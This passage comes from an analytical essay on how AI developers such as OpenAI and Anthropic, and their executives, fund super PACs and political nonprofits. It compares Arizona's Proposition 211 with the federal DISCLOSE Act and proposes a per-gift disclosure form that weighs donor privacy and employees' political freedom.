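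Leamer may have written "OpenAI" when he meant its president. Leading the Future's donor lists support the denial as it applies to the super PAC, but outsiders can't check it for Build American AI, whose donors are private. His remark about having a say is harder to resolve because no public filing covers a donor's influence over the group.

Anthropic announced both of its gifts to Public First Action, stating the amounts and a general purpose. But according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic revealed that the money couldn't pay for election work only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions from government contractors. Until then, politicians could believe that Anthropic's $20 million was available to defend them. Transformer argues that this let Public First Action appear to have electoral power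 without having to use it. A company that benefits from a false impression about its money has a particular duty to correct that impression.

Anthropic's July announcement stated the restriction but didn't mention Amodei's gift to Public First PAC, which the press had reported five days before.

Google and Meta have employee-funded PACs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*, and those PACs' gifts to federal candidates appear in FEC reports. Both companies also publish lists of the trade associations and policy groups they support, generally without saying how much each receives. Meta's super PACs have to name Meta as their donor, but viewers can't tell who is paying from PAC names such as Making Our Tomorrow. Little is public about any political giving by xAI itself, though Elon Musk's personal gifts to super PACs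 appear in FEC reports.

The Center for Political Accountability's *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* independently scores S&P 500 companies, including Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, on 24 measures of political spending disclosure and board oversight. The average score was 60.4 per cent, up from 39.8 in 2015, and 112 companies scored 90 or more. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, scored zero for the second year running, though that is weak evidence about xAI.

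The index doesn't rate OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because all three were private companies when it came out. It relies only on what companies publish on their own websites and measures disclosure of the company's money, so OpenAI could in principle earn a high score while its president gave a super PAC $12.5 million. Bruce Freed, who runs the centre, told Inc. (2026) that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company" and that boards should consider them.

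### A disclosure for each gift

An AI developer could publish a short form for every political gift, including gifts to nonprofits that fund election groups. The form's nine items would cover the links that federal filings miss.

| Item | Question it answers | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Which group got the money? | Yes for a super PAC, usually not for a nonprofit |
| Amount | How much does the group depend on this donor? | Yes for a super PAC, usually not for a nonprofit |
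| Date of payment | Did the money arrive shortly before an election or a vote on a bill? | Yes for a super PAC, usually not for a nonprofit |
| Conditions | May the group spend the money on elections? | Only if the company publishes the agreement |
| Who decided | Did the board, the chief executive or the policy staff approve it? | No |
| Contact about races or messages | Does the group make its own decisions? | No, unless messages leak or an investigator obtains them |
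| Shared vendors | Could a consultant carry information between the company, the group and a campaign? | Partly, from payment records |
| Executives' gifts of $100,000 or more | Are the company's leaders paying for election work that the company avoids? | Yes for super PACs, usually not for nonprofits |
| Bills at stake | What could the company gain or lose? | Partly, from lobbying reports |

The entry on contact matters most for judging whether a group is independent of the company. It should give the date and subject of any conversation in which the company and the group discussed candidates, ads or targets. The entry also helps show whether the group is independent of candidates, because an AI company's lobbyists talk to legislators as part of their job. If a lobbyist hears from Marsh's campaign manager on Monday that the campaign can't afford television, then has lunch with the super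 PAC's director on Tuesday, the company has become a possible channel between the campaign and the super PAC.

Outsiders can't verify that entry, so a company could have a senior officer sign it and an outside auditor review the supporting records once a year. A signed statement has some value even without an audit. Leamer's messages were newsworthy because OpenAI had put its position in writing, and reporters could compare the messages with it.

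The form also needs precise wording on conditions. Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him. A company that bars a group from influencing elections should say whether its money can pay for such an ad.

Here is how much of the form a reader could fill in today for one gift from each network.

| Item | Brockman's gift to Leading the Future | Anthropic's second gift to Public First Action |
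|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A super PAC | A 501(c)(4) group |
| Amount | $12.5 million, with the same from Anna Brockman | $20 million |
| Date of payment | 12 September 2025 | Unknown; announced 21 July 2026 |
| Conditions | Unknown | No use to influence elections; full agreement unknown |
| Who decided | Brockman, by his own and OpenAI's account | Unknown |
| Contact about races or messages | Unknown | Unknown |
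| Shared vendors | Unknown | Unknown |
| Executives' other large gifts | Brockman's $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. | Amodei's $1 million to Public First PAC |
| Bills at stake | A federal law overriding state AI laws, and state bills such as the RAISE Act | Names no bill; supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models |

The amounts are easy to find, but the entries for contact and vendors are blank for both. Leading the Future's super PACs route most of their payments through two obscure Delaware companies, and Public First Action doesn't have to publish its payments at all. Brockman's gift was personal, so OpenAI would list it only as an executive's gift, alongside the $12.5 million he gave MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. Gizmodo reports that his wife gave the same amount to the group.

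The last row is useful because a group's positions can change along with a donor's. Transformer reports that OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards. Leading the Future then endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after spending millions against its co-author, Bores.

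OpenAI might have influenced those changes. But SB 315 had already passed when Build American AI endorsed it, so the nonprofit may only have been accepting defeat. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders gave Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans did, has long opposed state AI laws, and another group it backs fought both bills. A dated record of what each donor wanted and when it spoke to the group would help distinguish between these explanations.

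### Laws that trace money to its source

Arizona already requires part of this. In 2022, 72 per cent of its voters approved the Voters' Right to Know Act, which requires groups that advertise in state and local elections to name the original source of the money. According to the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), the Act applies to a group that accepts donations and spends more than $50,000 on ads in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in others, during one election cycle.

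Before using a donation for campaign ads, the group must tell the donor and wait 21 days, unless the donor agrees sooner. If the donor refuses, the group can't use that money for campaign ads. If the group uses the money, it must name everyone who contributed more than $5,000 of it, directly or through other groups, along with the groups that passed the money on. The ads must name the three largest original donors.

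Suppose an AI investor gives $1 million to one nonprofit, which passes $200,000 to a second nonprofit, and the second spends it on ads in the race for governor. The second nonprofit has to name both the investor and the first nonprofit. In a federal race, the investor could go unnamed because the money first passed through a nonprofit.

The court pointed out that a donor has to reveal where its own money came from only if the group asks in writing, and that nothing in the Act expressly requires the group to ask. A group that preferred not to know could try to use this gap, although donors must keep records for five years and show them to the state's election commission on request. The Act also exempts people who buy ads with their own money, but in that case the source is already clear.

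On 29 June 2026, the Arizona Supreme Court rejected the broadest challenge to Proposition 211, brought by two conservative groups and two anonymous donors, along with their claim that the law violated a right to privacy. They can still pursue a narrower claim that it violates their own freedom of speech, and Campaign Legal Center's *In a Victory for Voters, Arizona Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 211* explains that they may try to prove "actual, serious harm". The challengers relied only on the state constitution, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the law complies with the First Amendment.

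Democrats have introduced the DISCLOSE Act, a bill to trace donors, in every session of Congress since 2010. All 47 senators in the Democratic caucus sponsor the 2026 version, according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2026). Even in a Democratic Senate, Republicans could filibuster the bill, and Trump could veto it.

Under the bill's text, published by the Office of Senator Whitehouse, an organisation that spends more than $10,000 on elections in a two-year cycle would have to report donors of $10,000 or more within 24 hours. Giving money to another group would count as election spending if the giver had reason to know that the group would spend $50,000 on elections within two years. Public First Action's transfers to its super PACs would clearly count, so it would have to name its large donors, and its head would have to certify that nobody had coordinated the spending with a candidate.

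The bill exempts donors who forbid in writing the use of their money in elections, provided the group obeys and keeps the money in a separate account. Anthropic's gifts would probably be exempt if Public First Action has such an account. The law would then reveal the donors whose money did go to the super PACs, which would be a large gain, but it wouldn't require the group to name Anthropic. Arizona's law similarly leaves donors who refuse to fund ads undisclosed.

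That exception is reasonable for someone who gives to a charity-like group and doesn't want to fund its politics. But a large restricted gift can free the group's other money for elections, and filings under either law would not show this. The company would still need to disclose such a gift voluntarily.

The bill would also do little about the Delaware companies. It would make groups name the firms they pay, but Think Big and American Mission already do that, and the firms' own subcontractors would stay hidden. It would, however, require outside groups to identify their top funders in video, text and audio ads, according to the Office of Senator Whitehouse's *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026).

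### Donor privacy and retaliation

People have good reasons to want some donations kept private. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from getting the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because its members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give state officials the names of their major donors. Roll Call's *Supreme Court wipes out California nonprofit donor disclosure law* (2021) reported that two charities had argued the rule exposed donors to "potential intimidation, retaliation, and harassment". The Arizona Capitol Times reported that Arizona's challengers made similar arguments about doxxing, the publication of someone's private details to encourage harassment.

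The California rule covered charities whether or not they were involved in elections. Courts have been much more receptive to disclosure of election money. In its decision on party spending, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) treated disclosure laws as a way to prevent corruption while restricting speech less than spending limits do. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Supreme Court Reaffirms Its Embrace of Political Disclosure* (2026), by Freed and the former FEC commissioner Karl Sandstrom, predicts that more states will extend disclosure to nonprofits and trade associations. That may be optimistic, since Freed's organisation campaigns for disclosure and the Court was discussing money given to parties.

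The case for privacy is strongest for small donors to unpopular causes, and high disclosure thresholds keep their names private. A nurse who gives $200 to a group that wants to ban data centres would stay anonymous under either law. The case is much weaker for an investor who gives $5 million to elect people who will write the rules for the investor's business. An officeholder who benefits from the gift will often know about it anyway, and then secrecy only hides it from voters.

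Government retaliation is a more serious worry for companies. An administration can cancel contracts, open investigations or attack a chief executive by name. The Trump administration's order to stop using Anthropic's models showed how much damage an administration can do to a developer, whatever the reason for the order. Some of Public First Action's unnamed donors may be companies or investors with similar fears.

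The safety exceptions in these laws would do little to help such donors. Arizona's applies only to a serious risk of physical harm. The DISCLOSE Act's exception covers "reprisals" as well as threats and harassment, but a donor would need specific evidence, and criticism or social ostracism wouldn't be enough. An AI company that feared losing a contract might not have that evidence until it had lost one.

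Secrecy also creates risks for the donor. Freed and Sandstrom point out that officials increasingly have close ties to 501(c)(4) groups, or even control them, and can pressure companies to contribute. The company then loses control over how the money is spent. FirstEnergy paid a $230 million penalty over the $60 million it gave to Larry Householder's group. A company with a firm rule of publishing every gift can easily refuse a politician who asks for a secret one.

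### Employees' political freedom

A company that collected information about its employees' donations could easily pressure them. An engineer at OpenAI might hesitate to support a critic of the company if she had to report the gift to her manager. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities.

A sensible form would therefore cover only large gifts by directors and senior executives. A threshold of $100,000 would have included the gifts by Brockman and Amodei but left out most OpenAI executives who gave in 2025, since Gizmodo describes most of their gifts as a few thousand dollars. It would also leave out almost everything ordinary staff give. Transformer's *Anthropic* lists 384 employee contributions to AnthroPAC totalling about $360,000, an average of under $1,000, and 80 to Bores's campaign averaging about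 $3,300.

Executives' gifts to super PACs are already public, because campaigns and PACs have to report the employer of anyone who gives more than $200. A company that listed them would reveal no new gifts, but it could say which ones it had discussed with the donor. The law lets executives keep their gifts to political nonprofits private, and publishing those would give up that privacy. An executive who finds that unacceptable could avoid such gifts while in the job, which is a fair condition for someone with authority over how a company deals with the government.

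### The cost of disclosing alone

The paperwork would be trivial for a company worth close to a trillion dollars that makes two or three political gifts a year. A company that discloses more than its rivals mainly risks giving critics more to attack. Reporters could ask why an Anthropic policy director had met Public First Action before a primary, while Meta avoided similar questions because it had not published its meetings. Political opponents could also learn which issues and races the company cared about.

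Some of that disadvantage is unavoidable, but competitors that stay silent can come to be embarrassed by it. In the foreword to the Center for Political Accountability's index, the Harvard law professor John Coates describes how investors can ask a company why it doesn't disclose what other companies disclose. Repeated comparisons like this may help explain why the number of S&P 500 companies scoring 90 or more on the index has quadrupled since 2015, though many other pressures changed over the same decade.

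OpenAI and Anthropic don't yet have public shareholders, but Campaign Legal Center notes that both are moving towards a stock market listing, which would expose them to shareholder pressure for disclosure. Shareholders can propose disclosure policies at annual meetings and sometimes get results without a vote. In 2026 a shareholder sued a company that had left such a proposal off the ballot, and the company settled by adopting part of it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*.

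Employees have played a similar role in the meantime. OpenAI published its June statement shortly after staff pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May. Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the post because he and his colleagues could show it to congressional staff. Public statements like this can help employees who have to explain their company's position in Washington.

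A developer that doesn't want to go first could promise to publish the full form once two rivals publish theirs. It could also require recipients to name every donor above $100,000 as a condition of its gifts. If Anthropic had attached that condition to its $40 million, Public First Action would have had to choose between the money and its donors' anonymity. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans could have asked the same of Build American AI before funding the network it belongs to.
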